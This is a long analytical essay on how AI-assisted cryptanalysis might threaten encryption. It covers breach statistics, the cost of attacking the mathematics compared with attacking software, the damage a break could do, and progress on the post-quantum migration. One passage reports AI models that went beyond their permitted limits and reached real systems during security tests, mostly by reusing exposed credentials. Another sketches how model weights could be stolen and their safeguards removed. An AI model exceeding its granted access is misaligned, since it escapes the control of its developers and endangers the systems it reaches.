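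An example with invented numbers shows how little we can infer from the companies' statements. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a well-funded state could use one of the attacks on real keys today. Suppose also that the companies would announce a 2027 deadline with 90% probability if such an attack existed and 45% if it didn't. The announcement then raises the estimate from 20% to 33%. But the companies also said there was no immediate threat. If they would say so with 50% probability when a usable attack existed and 95% when it didn't, the estimate falls to 21%, close to where it started.

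### What "not immediate" leaves open

The US agencies ruled out a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Valsorda notes that this would allow for an attack that works now but that few organizations could afford to run. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". That would be true of an attack too slow for anyone to run, but also of a practical one known only to a few trustworthy people, in which case the public would be safe only as long as it stayed secret.

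The elliptic curve P-256, for example, is supposed to offer 128 bits of security. If an attack cut that to 110 bits, a million machines each performing a trillion steps a second would still need about 40 million years to recover one key. At 90 bits they would need 39 years, and at 80 bits two weeks. A cryptographer might call the curve broken in all three cases. Officials could honestly say that the first two posed no immediate threat, and that the third was not widespread, since few attackers own a million such machines. A thousandfold improvement in the attack would cut the time from 39 years to two weeks, and researchers have improved attacks on other schemes by much more than that.

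The answer also depends on how long a secret has to last. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much care whether somebody can read his Amazon purchases by then. An attack that only becomes practical in 2040 would be useless against a bank password from 2026, because the customer will have changed it. But it could still reveal an informant's name in a message that a foreign agency recorded in 2026.

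## Cheaper routes through software, keys and people

Even when an attack on the mathematics of encryption works, attackers usually have easier ways to get the same thing. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, stated this as a law of security in his 2003 Turing Award lecture: "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Kabay (2004) reports in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* that Shamir knew of no major security failure in which hackers had relied on heavy cryptanalysis, because they usually found a much easier method. For example, a thief who has a bank customer's password can empty the account no matter how strong the encryption is.

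Some of the evidence in the lecture was thin. Shamir cited US police wiretaps from 2002, when investigators found encryption in 16 of about 1,300 state and local cases and in no federal ones. Encryption never stopped them from getting the evidence they needed, but so few suspects used it that the police rarely had anything to bypass. The law has held up, though. Shamir repeated it at a later RSA Conference and was not surprised that it still held, according to Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’*.

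One famous exception is Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012 that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers used a weakness in MD5, an old hash function, to create two certificates with the same fingerprint and so forge a Microsoft signature. Flame could then spread by posing as a Windows update. Cryptographers had known since 2004 that MD5 was weak, but Flame's makers used an unpublished variant of the attack.

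Shamir's law describes what attackers do when the ciphers are strong and everything around them is weak. They avoid the mathematics because it is harder to attack. The law is therefore good evidence of how attackers behave now, but poor evidence of what they would do if someone gave them an easy way to break the ciphers.

### How breaches begin

Two large reports count the ways attackers get into organizations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, with data from police forces, insurers and incident investigators. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials (passwords and other login details).

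| How the attackers first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by email, text or phone | 16% | 17% |
| Used stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Won somebody's trust with an invented story | 6% | Not listed |
| Used an earlier break-in, often by another gang | Not listed | 10% |

The columns leave out smaller categories, and the two companies define their categories differently. Even so, their figures for software flaws are close, which is reassuring given how different their clients are. Finance and insurance are a little unusual in that phishing works almost as often as exploiting software flaws (20% and 22%, according to Verizon).

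The table also understates the role of passwords and people because it counts only the first step of each breach. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied, and that human action or error contributed to 62%.

This was the first time in the report's 19 years that stolen credentials had lost the top position. Part of the change could come from how Verizon sorts incidents, since TechTarget points out that it now counts invented stories separately from credential misuse. But the two together make up 19%, still far below 31%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the change to slow patching. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier,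 and the median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43. AI is not the main explanation, because the data end in autumn 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted hacking.

Neither company lists cryptanalysis among the ways attackers get in. Some attackers may have used it undetected, because investigators could easily mistake a calculated key for a stolen one. But there can't be many such cases among ordinary criminals, because a gang that could calculate any key it wanted wouldn't keep phoning help desks and pretending to have forgotten a password.

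### What AI has done to these routes

So far AI has made it easier to get around encryption without breaking it. In April, when Anthropic (2026) announced a project to secure important software, it said Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

A few of the flaws were in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, which other programs use to encrypt and sign data. They affected the code for TLS, which protects web traffic; SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers; and a standard way of using AES. Anthropic says that such flaws could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications, and that one critical flaw let attackers bypass a certificate check.

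A mathematical break would give an attacker much the same powers as these bugs. So in April 2026, somebody who wanted to impersonate a bank had more reason to read the bank's cryptographic code than to study elliptic curves. Unlike a mathematical break, these bugs could be fixed without changing any algorithm.

It is less clear how much Mythos changed in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that announcements tend to conflate. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of the second skill and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

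The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 large organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of model use to people searching for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. The best test was curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, which several AI tools had already examined. Mythos reported five problems in curl, of which four were false alarms and one was a minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's main advantage in searching is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious, so human experts waste less time.

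*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning that Britain's NCSC issued on November 24. Since September, attackers had been targeting ordinary victims using AI agents with hacking tools that security testers had built for their own work. The agents were fast, persistent and cheap to run, but also noisy, which made them easy to detect for now. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

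Attackers in Verizon's earlier data also preferred familiar methods. The median attacker used AI for help with 15 documented techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware observations involved a technique with at most one known earlier example.

AI can do more than repeat known attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by December 1 two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated system in which the testers had planted no flaw. Criminals mostly exploit old weaknesses because so many remain unfixed.

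AI models that go beyond their permitted limits have behaved similarly. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. This fits the view that an AI acting against its developers' wishes would seldom need cryptanalysis, though it doesn't show what a model would do against a well-defended target.

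### What a mathematical break adds

A cryptographic break would add little to most crimes against most people, but it could add a great deal in a few situations where attackers can't get the same result by exploiting software, stealing keys or deceiving people.

Old recorded traffic is the clearest case in which stealing passwords or keys can't replace cryptanalysis. Modern browsers and servers run a fresh key exchange for each visit and delete the secret afterwards. Someone who breaks into a bank in 2030 can't find the key to a session from 2026, because neither side still has it. If the software generated the key properly, an attacker who recorded the session can recover the key only by solving the mathematical problem behind the exchange.

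The contents of the session may survive elsewhere, though. Banks keep account records for years, and an intruder can copy them from a database without decrypting anything. Breaking the encryption helps an attacker most when both parties delete the contents or guard them well, as with phone calls, disappearing messages and some diplomatic traffic.

It would also let an eavesdropper listen without entering anyone's computer. Spies are already good at staying hidden. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median intruder went undetected for 122 days, and one family of malware on network equipment stayed in place for nearly 400. Kutscher describes spies who took over routers and similar devices and used the built-in monitoring features to collect passwords and other data as they passed. They didn't have to break a cipher, but they had to leave something on the device, and investigators eventually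 found it. An agency that taps a cable and decrypts the recording in its own building leaves nothing for the victim to find.

This advantage depends on being able to collect the traffic. A state can tap cables or compel a telephone company to cooperate, but a criminal on another continent usually can't. The criminal may still have to break into a router, which removes much of the stealth.

Signatures are different because an attacker doesn't need to collect any secret traffic. Every customer's computer needs a company's public key to check the company's software updates, and an attacker can copy the key from any of them. A thief can already steal the matching private key, but has to do so one company at a time, and some owners protect their keys extremely well. Certificate authorities, for example, keep their most important private keys on machines with no network connection. A mathematical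 attack starts from the public key, so guarding the private key doesn't prevent it.

A company whose key has been stolen can also withdraw it and issue a new one. If the signature scheme itself is broken, the attacker can calculate the new private key from the new public key, so replacing the key delays the attacker only for as long as the calculation takes. The attacker still has to deliver the forged update, as Flame's makers did, which may require some ordinary hacking. But one forged update could reach every customer who trusts that company.

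None of these cases can be fixed just by patching one product. A bank can escape a bug in one cryptography library by switching to another, but switching won't help if elliptic-curve signatures themselves are broken, because those in the other library will be insecure too.

Most criminals have little use for these advantages. Verizon attributes 98% of breaches in finance and insurance to financial motives and only 3% to espionage (some breaches have more than one motive). Espionage accounts for 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. A cryptographic break would therefore matter less to a thief choosing among bank customers than to a foreign agency interested in an aircraft design or a university laboratory, especially if the target has already fixed its weak passwords and old software.

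### When a break becomes the cheaper option

Attacks on software tend to cost something for every victim, while a mathematical break might cost a fortune once and very little afterwards. An example with invented prices shows how this affects the choice. Suppose breaking into a target through its software costs $20,000. Suppose a mathematical break costs $50 million to discover and develop, and then $100 for each key. For N targets, the two cost the same when

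20,000 × N = 50,000,000 + 100 × N.

This gives N = 50,000,000 / 19,900, or about 2,500 targets. At 100 targets, the software route costs $2 million and the break costs just over $50 million. At 100,000 targets, the software route costs $2 billion and the break costs $60 million. Cryptanalysis could therefore be a very good way to surveil a whole country, though it is a poor way to rob a single bank.

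The answer is sensitive to the prices:

| Change to the example | Targets needed before the break is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | About 2,500 |
| AI cuts the software route to $2,000 a target | About 26,000 |
| The search for a break has only a 1 in 10 chance of success | About 25,000 |
| The break costs $10,000 a key | About 5,000 |
| The break costs $20,000 a key or more | It never is |
| Better security raises the software route to $200,000 a target | About 250 |

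The price per key matters more than the cost of discovering the attack, because attacking more targets spreads out the cost of discovery but doesn't lower the price per key. At an assumed dollar an hour, the 30 years of processor time spent on RSA-896 would cost roughly $260,000 for that one key. An attacker would choose that method over a $20,000 exploit only if the exploit were impossible.

Discovery may, however, cost much less than $50 million. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on the search that produced the HAWK attack. At that figure, with everything else unchanged, the break would be cheaper after about five targets. If somebody else publishes the attack, an attacker has no discovery cost to recover and saves money from the first target.

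The example makes the break look cheaper by comparison than it may be, because it assumes attackers build each software attack separately. A single flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of organizations, so software attacks can also have a large initial cost and a small cost per victim. If an exploit cost $1 million to develop and $500 per use, the break would be cheaper only after about 122,500 targets. Phishing can cost even less than such an exploit.

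A mathematical break can also remain useful for longer than a software exploit, as long as it stays secret. Every use of an exploit risks exposing it, and once a patch is released, the exploit stops working on each machine that installs it. A careful eavesdropper can use a mathematical break for years without giving victims any reason to change their keys.

An intruder who takes over a computer can read its files, switch on its microphone or lock its owner out, whereas an eavesdropper gets only what passes over the network and pays extra to collect it. Ransomware gangs, which accounted for 48% of the breaches Verizon analyzed, need control of the machines. The median payment was $139,875, but 69% of victims paid nothing. If the median is typical, gangs receive an average of around $43,000 per victim, including those who don't pay. Even a $20,000 exploit could therefore be profitable, which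 leaves gangs little reason to invest in cryptanalysis.

Counting targets can also be misleading. An attacker might pay millions of dollars for a certificate authority's signing key alone, without needing 2,500 other targets to justify the cost.

### If the cheap routes close

The case against worrying about cryptanalysis depends on software staying easy to attack, and that could change. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to patch bugs in some of them before the proofs would work.

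Formal verification means proving that a program has some property. Suppose a program stores ten items and should never try to read an eleventh. A tester can run it on a million inputs and still miss one that makes it do so. A proof uses the logic of the code to show that no permitted input can. A separate program then checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, but a person still has to make sure that Claude proved the property that matters.

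Such proofs used to be too expensive for almost all software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI can do comparable work on ordinary libraries at a modest price, whole categories of software flaw could become rare in the most important products.

The proofs cover less than the phrase "verified software" suggests. One result, for a library for RISC-V processors, shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. That is valuable, but it doesn't cover every use of the library or every kind of mistake. And 123 libraries are a small fraction of the software a large bank runs.

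Proving that code is correct also doesn't make the underlying mathematics harder to break. Even if Claude proved that a program carries out elliptic-curve signatures exactly as the standard requires, an attacker with a fast way to calculate discrete logarithms could still forge signatures.

Safer software would raise the share of successful attacks that use cryptanalysis. Suppose 1,000 serious attacks succeed in a year and one of them, or 0.1%, uses cryptanalysis. If better code and better logins prevent 90% of the others, about 100 attacks remain and the share rises to about 1%, even though attackers are no better at cryptanalysis. The next dollar spent on cryptographic defence might then do more good than it would have a year earlier.

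The absolute number could also rise, because attackers who lose one route look for another. In the cost example, making the software route ten times as expensive cut the number of targets needed from about 2,500 to about 250. An intelligence agency that could no longer get into foreign ministries through old routers would have a stronger reason to pay for cryptanalysts or computing time.

There is little sign of this happening yet. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI allows people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But a patch protects only those who install it, and Verizon's figures show that organizations were falling further behind on patching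 even before the number of patches surged. Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

Attacks through software, keys and people will probably become harder at some organizations before others. Large cloud companies, governments and AI laboratories can afford verified code and staff to install patches at night, but a small clinic with an old server can't, and thieves will keep getting in the usual way. The organizations that block these easier attacks first are also among those whose data a state would most like to read, so mathematical attacks could become important for these organizations long before they appear in statistics on how breaches begin.

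Some of the best defences against deception also depend on cryptography. A passkey, for example, replaces a password with a private key that stays on the customer's phone or computer and signs a fresh challenge at each login. A fraudster on the telephone can't talk the customer into reading it out. Most passkeys use signatures based on P-256, the elliptic curve at the centre of the suspicions about the unpublished findings. An attacker who could calculate a P-256 private key would still need the customer's public key or a signature made with the private one, and neither is normally public. Passkeys therefore remain a large improvement on passwords, but they make customers' security depend slightly more on the assumption that private keys are hard to calculate, and less on good judgement.

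## How much harm a break would do and how fast it could be repaired

The damage from a mathematical break depends mainly on which primitive fails and whether a substitute is already installed. Web browsers, for example, include substitutes for some primitives but not others, and switching to an installed substitute is much faster than agreeing on a new scheme.

### If RSA or elliptic curves fell

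A practical attack on elliptic curves would now do more harm to signatures than to new key exchanges. Most people's browsers now add ML-KEM to the key exchange, so an eavesdropper who could break only the curve still couldn't read sessions that use it. But websites still prove their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker who calculated a certificate authority's signing key could issue a certificate in a bank's name, sit between the customer and the bank, and run a separate encrypted session with each. ML-KEM wouldn't help, because the customer would be exchanging keys with the attacker.

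If elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, AES, hash functions and the post-quantum schemes would still work. RSA might too, since factoring is a different problem. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that operators can't yet upgrade. A bank could get an RSA certificate within a day or so, but this wouldn't protect its customers while their browsers still accepted elliptic-curve certificates, because an attacker could forge one. The repair would be complete only when browsers rejected elliptic-curve certificates, and every site that hadn't switched would then stop working.

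If RSA fell as well, the main replacement for signatures would be ML-DSA.

### If structured lattices fell

The usual post-quantum key exchange on the web is X25519MLKEM768, which Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* describes as a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519, an older exchange based on Curve25519. If someone broke only ML-KEM, these connections would be about as safe as they were before the upgrade. Systems that use ML-KEM alone for key exchange, or ML-DSA alone for signatures, would have no second algorithm to protect them if the one they use were broken.

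Substitutes exist, but they are bulkier. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, a scheme based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. Another candidate, FrodoKEM, uses unstructured lattices, and its smallest public key is about 9,600 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512. For signatures, NIST has already standardized SLH-DSA, which relies only on a hash function. Its smallest signature in the 2024 standard is 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. A laptop can easily handle these sizes, but they may be too large for a smart card or a cheap sensor.

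### If no public-key encryption survived

Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Minicrypt to a world with secure ciphers but no public-key encryption. Digital signatures would still work there, because they need only a hash function. To sign a yes-or-no answer, the bank picks two long random numbers and publishes the hash of each, one labelled "yes" and the other "no". To sign "yes", it reveals the first number. Anyone can check that the number matches the published hash, and nobody else could have found it without reversing the hash function. Leslie Lamport described this method in 1979. Each pair of numbers is good for only one signature, so SLH-DSA uses a more elaborate version that puts a vast supply of such keys under one short public key.

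A computer in Minicrypt could therefore still check a software update, and a browser could still recognize its bank. But the two could not agree on a fresh secret while somebody listened. Ralph Merkle came up with a partial solution in 1974:

1. The browser sends n puzzles, each containing a serial number and a key, and each taking about n steps to solve.
2. The bank solves one at random and announces its serial number, so both sides now know which key to use.
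3. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that serial number and has to solve about half of them, which takes n²/2 steps.

With n = 2^30, the bank does about a billion steps and the eavesdropper about 2^59. At a trillion steps a second, the eavesdropper would finish in a week, and the browser would have to send tens of gigabytes for that week of protection. In 2009 Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved that no method can do much better if it uses the hash function only as a black box.

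People would have to go back to sharing secrets in advance. Mobile phone operators already do this, since each SIM card holds a key that the operator also has, and a bank could give its customers a key on a card. This works badly for strangers. A thousand organizations that wanted a separate key for every pair would need 499,500 keys, so most would probably rely on a central service that held everyone's keys and could read their messages. Online commerce could survive that, but private communication would depend on trusting that service.

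### If a major cipher or hash function fell

A break of AES that took little computing power would expose the contents of sessions, even those whose keys were agreed securely, as well as encrypted disks and backups. Digital signatures would still work. The web could recover quickly, because modern browsers and many servers already support ChaCha20, a cipher with a different design, and can switch to it by changing settings. Hardware with AES built into its circuits would take much longer to replace.

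For a hash function such as SHA-256, the harm depends on the kind of break. Attackers who could find two inputs with the same fingerprint could forge new certificates. Existing honest certificates would stay safe, because forging one requires matching a fingerprint the attacker didn't choose. The replacement would be SHA-3, which NIST standardized in 2015 partly to provide a backup with a different design. The switch could still be slow. Major browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates around the start of 2017, nearly 12 years after researchers published the first theoretical attack.

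### From a break to mass harm

Paoletto points out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography helps protect bank logins, cars and electrical grids. But an attacker needs several steps to cause mass harm, and breaking the cryptography completes only one or two of them. Commentators sometimes skip the rest and go straight to national disaster. For example, a Federal News Network commentary (2020) describes a scenario in which a hostile state has an early quantum computer, leaving everything from smart appliances to national security systems open to attack.

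Forged software updates offer the greatest reach. The attack would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker calculates a software company's private signing key from the public key on any customer's computer.
2. They write malicious software that runs reliably on the target machines.
3. They deliver it, either by breaking into the company's update servers or by controlling part of the network and forging the server's certificate.
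4. It gets past any other safeguards, such as a public log of genuine releases.
5. It reaches a large share of the machines before anyone stops the updates.
6. It does damage that the owners can't quickly undo from backups.

An attack using forged software updates seems most likely to fail at delivery and spread. Many companies send an update to a small share of customers first, and a forged update that crashed those customers' computers would soon attract attention.

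In 2017 Russian military hackers spread the NotPetya malware through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. They didn't need cryptanalysis, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. An attack would have to do at least 20 times as much damage to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An attack that large is conceivable. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers, though it wasn't designed to do damage. A forged update that wiped a tenth of the world's computers could be far worse.

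The hardest part of payment fraud is getting the money out. A thief who can forge a bank's digital signature still has to send believable instructions, avoid fraud checks and withdraw the money before anyone reverses the transfer. In 2016 thieves with stolen credentials tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. Ordinary card payments are also less exposed than they look, because chip cards use a symmetric key already shared with the issuing bank to request approval for a purchase.

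A break would lead to harm most directly in cryptocurrency. The public keys behind many coins are visible on a public ledger, so an attacker who can calculate the private keys can sign the coins over to themselves, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Bitcoin alone has at times been worth more than a trillion dollars, so paper losses could pass OpenAI's threshold. The thief would collect much less, because the price would collapse as soon as people understood what was happening.

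Attacking a power grid takes more patience. A forged login might get an attacker through the remote-access system, but they would then have to reach the control network, learn how its equipment works, get dangerous commands past the safety devices and keep operators from restoring power. Much industrial equipment accepts commands without any cryptographic check, so breaking cryptography helps little once the attacker is inside. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks cut off roughly 225,000 customers, and engineers restored power within hours. To kill thousands of people, an attacker would probably have to cause long outages in many places at once. A state that had already prepared the other steps might manage that in a war, but it could well have found a way in without cryptanalysis.

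Stealing an AI model's weights also takes more than a forged login. The thief has to find where the company stores the weights, get read access or take over a machine that has it, and copy them out unnoticed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which takes about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. A company can make this much slower by limiting outgoing traffic. The thief then needs enough processors to run the model, a way to remove its safeguards and a harmful use for it. If the company once sent the weights between data centres over a tapped line, protected only by an older key exchange, an eavesdropper who recorded the traffic could get them without breaking in.

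### How far the repair has got

Key exchange is the most advanced part of the repair. Cloudflare says 73% of human connections to its network now use post-quantum key exchange, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share was 29% at the start of 2025 and about half by that December, according to InfoQ (2025). Bots lag behind, and with them included, the share of all requests is 57.3%, up from 32.0% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*.

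This was quick because a few companies make most browsers and can update them automatically. The figures also cover only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often reaches the website's own server over a second connection, which may still use an older key exchange. Cloudflare didn't extend its public monitoring to those connections until February 2026 (Cloudflare, *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security*, 2026).

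The public web has barely started to adopt post-quantum signatures, mainly because they are so large. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for one based on P-256, and a browser usually receives several on each visit. According to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026), simply swapping in ML-DSA would push the opening exchange past 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5% of connections on real networks.

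Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, plan to avoid this with Merkle Tree Certificates. The authority arranges the records of many websites in a tree of hashes, where each hash combines the two below it. It signs only the top hash. A website proves that its record is in the tree by sending the hashes along one path. For a million websites, the path has 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The browser gets the large signatures on the top hash separately and reuses them for every site.

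Cloudflare expects to be ready to issue post-quantum website certificates by the end of March 2027. Browsers also have to accept them. Zorz (2026) reports that the company has applied to four root programs, which decide which authorities browsers and other software trust (*Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Cloudflare (2026) has also moved the date for its whole migration forward by two years.

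| Who | What has to be ready | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases | January 1, 2027 | Otto |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare | All its products and infrastructure | End of 2027 | GeekRadar |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 | Otto |
| US agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 | Matishak and Martin |
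| US agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | 2031 | Matishak and Martin |
| US agencies | Everything else | 2035 | Matishak and Martin |

Otto instead describes the June executive order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The dates for agencies may soon change anyway because, according to Soghoian, NIST says it will publish a faster schedule for retiring the older algorithms.

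Old equipment will probably take the longest to repair. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. Some devices can't switch to new cryptography at all. A car or an electricity meter may check its updates against a public key that the manufacturer fixed permanently in a chip. If somebody breaks that signature scheme, the manufacturer can't safely send a repair, because the device will also accept forged updates. Manufacturers that can change the key therefore need to do so before the break, while they can still prove the update comes from them.

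Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade on the scale of the year-2000 computer repairs, but without their years of planning and testing, could take important systems down. For a hospital, a botched migration in 2027 may well be more dangerous than an attack that only a rich state can afford.

### Why recorded traffic stays exposed

An eavesdropper who recorded a session with a bank in 2024 has the public key, the ciphertext and the encrypted messages. The bank can upgrade its server, but it can't re-encrypt the eavesdropper's copy. At the start of 2025, 71% of human connections to Cloudflare lacked post-quantum protection, and later upgrades won't protect any that eavesdroppers recorded.

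The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that some secrets will come out too early if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years a secret has to last, y is the number of years until the migration is finished, and z is the number of years until an attack works. Suppose x is 25, y is 4 and z is 15. A message sent just before the migration ends has to stay secret until year 29, but the attack arrives in year 15. Even if the migration finished today, messages just sent would need protection until year 25. A faster migration would therefore expose fewer messages but couldn't protect them all.

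The attacker may still have to be selective, since at $100 a key, $10 million would decrypt only 100,000 sessions. But encryption usually doesn't hide which computers were communicating, so an intelligence agency could start with a foreign ministry's sessions.

The only remedies for exposed secrets lie outside cryptography. A bank can make its customers change their passwords, and a government can move an informant to another country, but nobody can change a medical history. Signatures are easier to repair, because an attacker who forges a login in 2035 can't use it to enter a session that ended in 2026. This is a good reason to have upgraded key exchange first, though a practical attack on elliptic curves in the next year or two would come while signatures were still unprotected.

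### Why experts still recommend lattices

Within days of Anthropic's lattice papers, CIRG and the NSA urged organizations to keep moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The papers lowered confidence in the long-term security of lattice schemes, but they didn't make today's keys any easier to break, because the new attack needs vastly more resources than the old ones. CIRG compares the standards with what people would otherwise keep using. A much smaller quantum computer than the new lattice attack needs would break RSA and elliptic curves, so waiting would prolong the larger risk. The unpublished weaknesses, which the companies say don't affect the NIST standards, further weaken the case for the older schemes. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

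Confidence in ML-KEM can fall without changing the decision to move to it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the chance of a practical attack by 2040 is 40% for elliptic curves, and that the papers doubled it for ML-KEM from 3% to 6%. Moving to ML-KEM is still clearly better than staying with elliptic curves. A hybrid of the two is even better, because it fails only if both are broken. If the two risks were independent, the chance of that would be 0.4 × 0.06, or 2.4%. They probably aren't, because an AI that can break one is more likely to break the other, but the chance can't be higher than 6%.

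Adding X25519 to ML-KEM for extra protection lengthens the 1,184-byte public key by only 32 bytes. But if Valsorda is right that the common 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought, the security of the usual hybrid now depends almost entirely on ML-KEM. In that case, CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations would favour pairing ML-KEM with something like HQC, so that an attacker would need one new idea about lattices and another about error-correcting codes.

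This is also why CIRG strongly recommends that standards bodies prioritize more public-key schemes based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. Without them, a bank that lost confidence in lattices would have few tested alternatives. CIRG also advises organizations to use the highest security level each application can support and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. Building such systems may be the hardest of these steps, because many organizations don't have a complete list of where they use cryptography.

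### Is this a good time for AI to learn cryptanalysis?

In July 2026, Matthew Green took the view that there could be no better time for AI to find flaws in cryptographic schemes. This is easiest to defend for schemes that standards bodies are still comparing. When AI finds a flaw in a candidate, its designers lose some years of work. If AI found the same flaw a decade later, companies might have to replace millions of devices. The withdrawal of HAWK is a good example, and *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) calls it good news because the evaluation process worked. Wetmore writes for Entrust, which sells security products, but the point is sound. Green also hoped that schemes that survived the new scrutiny would deserve more trust than they do now.

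As Green acknowledged, the argument fails if AI undermines all the hard problems at once or if we live in Minicrypt. Organizations would then be ready to switch schemes but would have no secure replacement.

The best objection to Green's argument is that AI will keep improving after the migration ends. His argument works for flaws that AI finds while people are still choosing schemes, and for key exchange on the web they have largely chosen already. The models of 2036 will probably be much better at cryptanalysis than those of 2026, and manufacturers will by then have built the schemes into cars, satellites and power stations. ML-DSA's survival against this year's models is useful evidence that it is secure, but weaker evidence that it will withstand the models that exist halfway through a satellite's life.

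Green is still right that it would have been worse for these models to arrive much earlier or later. In 2016, there would have been no post-quantum standards to move to, and by 2036, much more equipment would have depended on whatever they broke. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on what people build now. A carmaker that permanently builds a single signature scheme into its chips in 2028 is relying on nobody breaking it before the last of those cars is scrapped. Including a second, unrelated scheme would let the carmaker switch if the first one failed.

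## What evidence should change the estimate

People who disagree about whether AI will "break encryption" often have different events in mind. A more precise question is how likely it is that somebody will have a practical way to break a widely used cryptographic primitive on ordinary computers by the end of 2031. An attack that recovered P-256 keys for $10 million each would count. Quantum attacks, exploits of faulty code, and breaks of seven-round AES or 1,024-bit RSA would not. Secret breaks have to count because they can do as much harm as public ones, so it may be years before anyone can score the forecast.

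The probability of catastrophe is separate from the probability of a break. To use invented figures, if the chance of a break were 20% and one break in 25 led to harm on the scale of OpenAI's definition, the chance of such harm would be 0.8%. Evidence can change either of the first two figures alone. For example, a faster attack on elliptic curves makes a break more likely, and a bank that replaces its signatures reduces the harm a break would do.

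### Existing forecasts

*When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, concerns 2048-bit RSA. In October 2024 the median answer from 40 forecasters was July 2040, with a 25% chance of it happening by July 2031. By December 2024 the site listed August 2045 for the same question. That five-year shift in about two months suggests that the forecast is not very stable. Metaculus also listed February 2047 for "When will 256 bit ECC become insecure?", which is about elliptic-curve cryptography.

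The RSA question doesn't specify a method, so an attack using a quantum computer would count. It also sets a low price limit, so an attack that cost $1 million a key would not count, even though it would be practical for a state.

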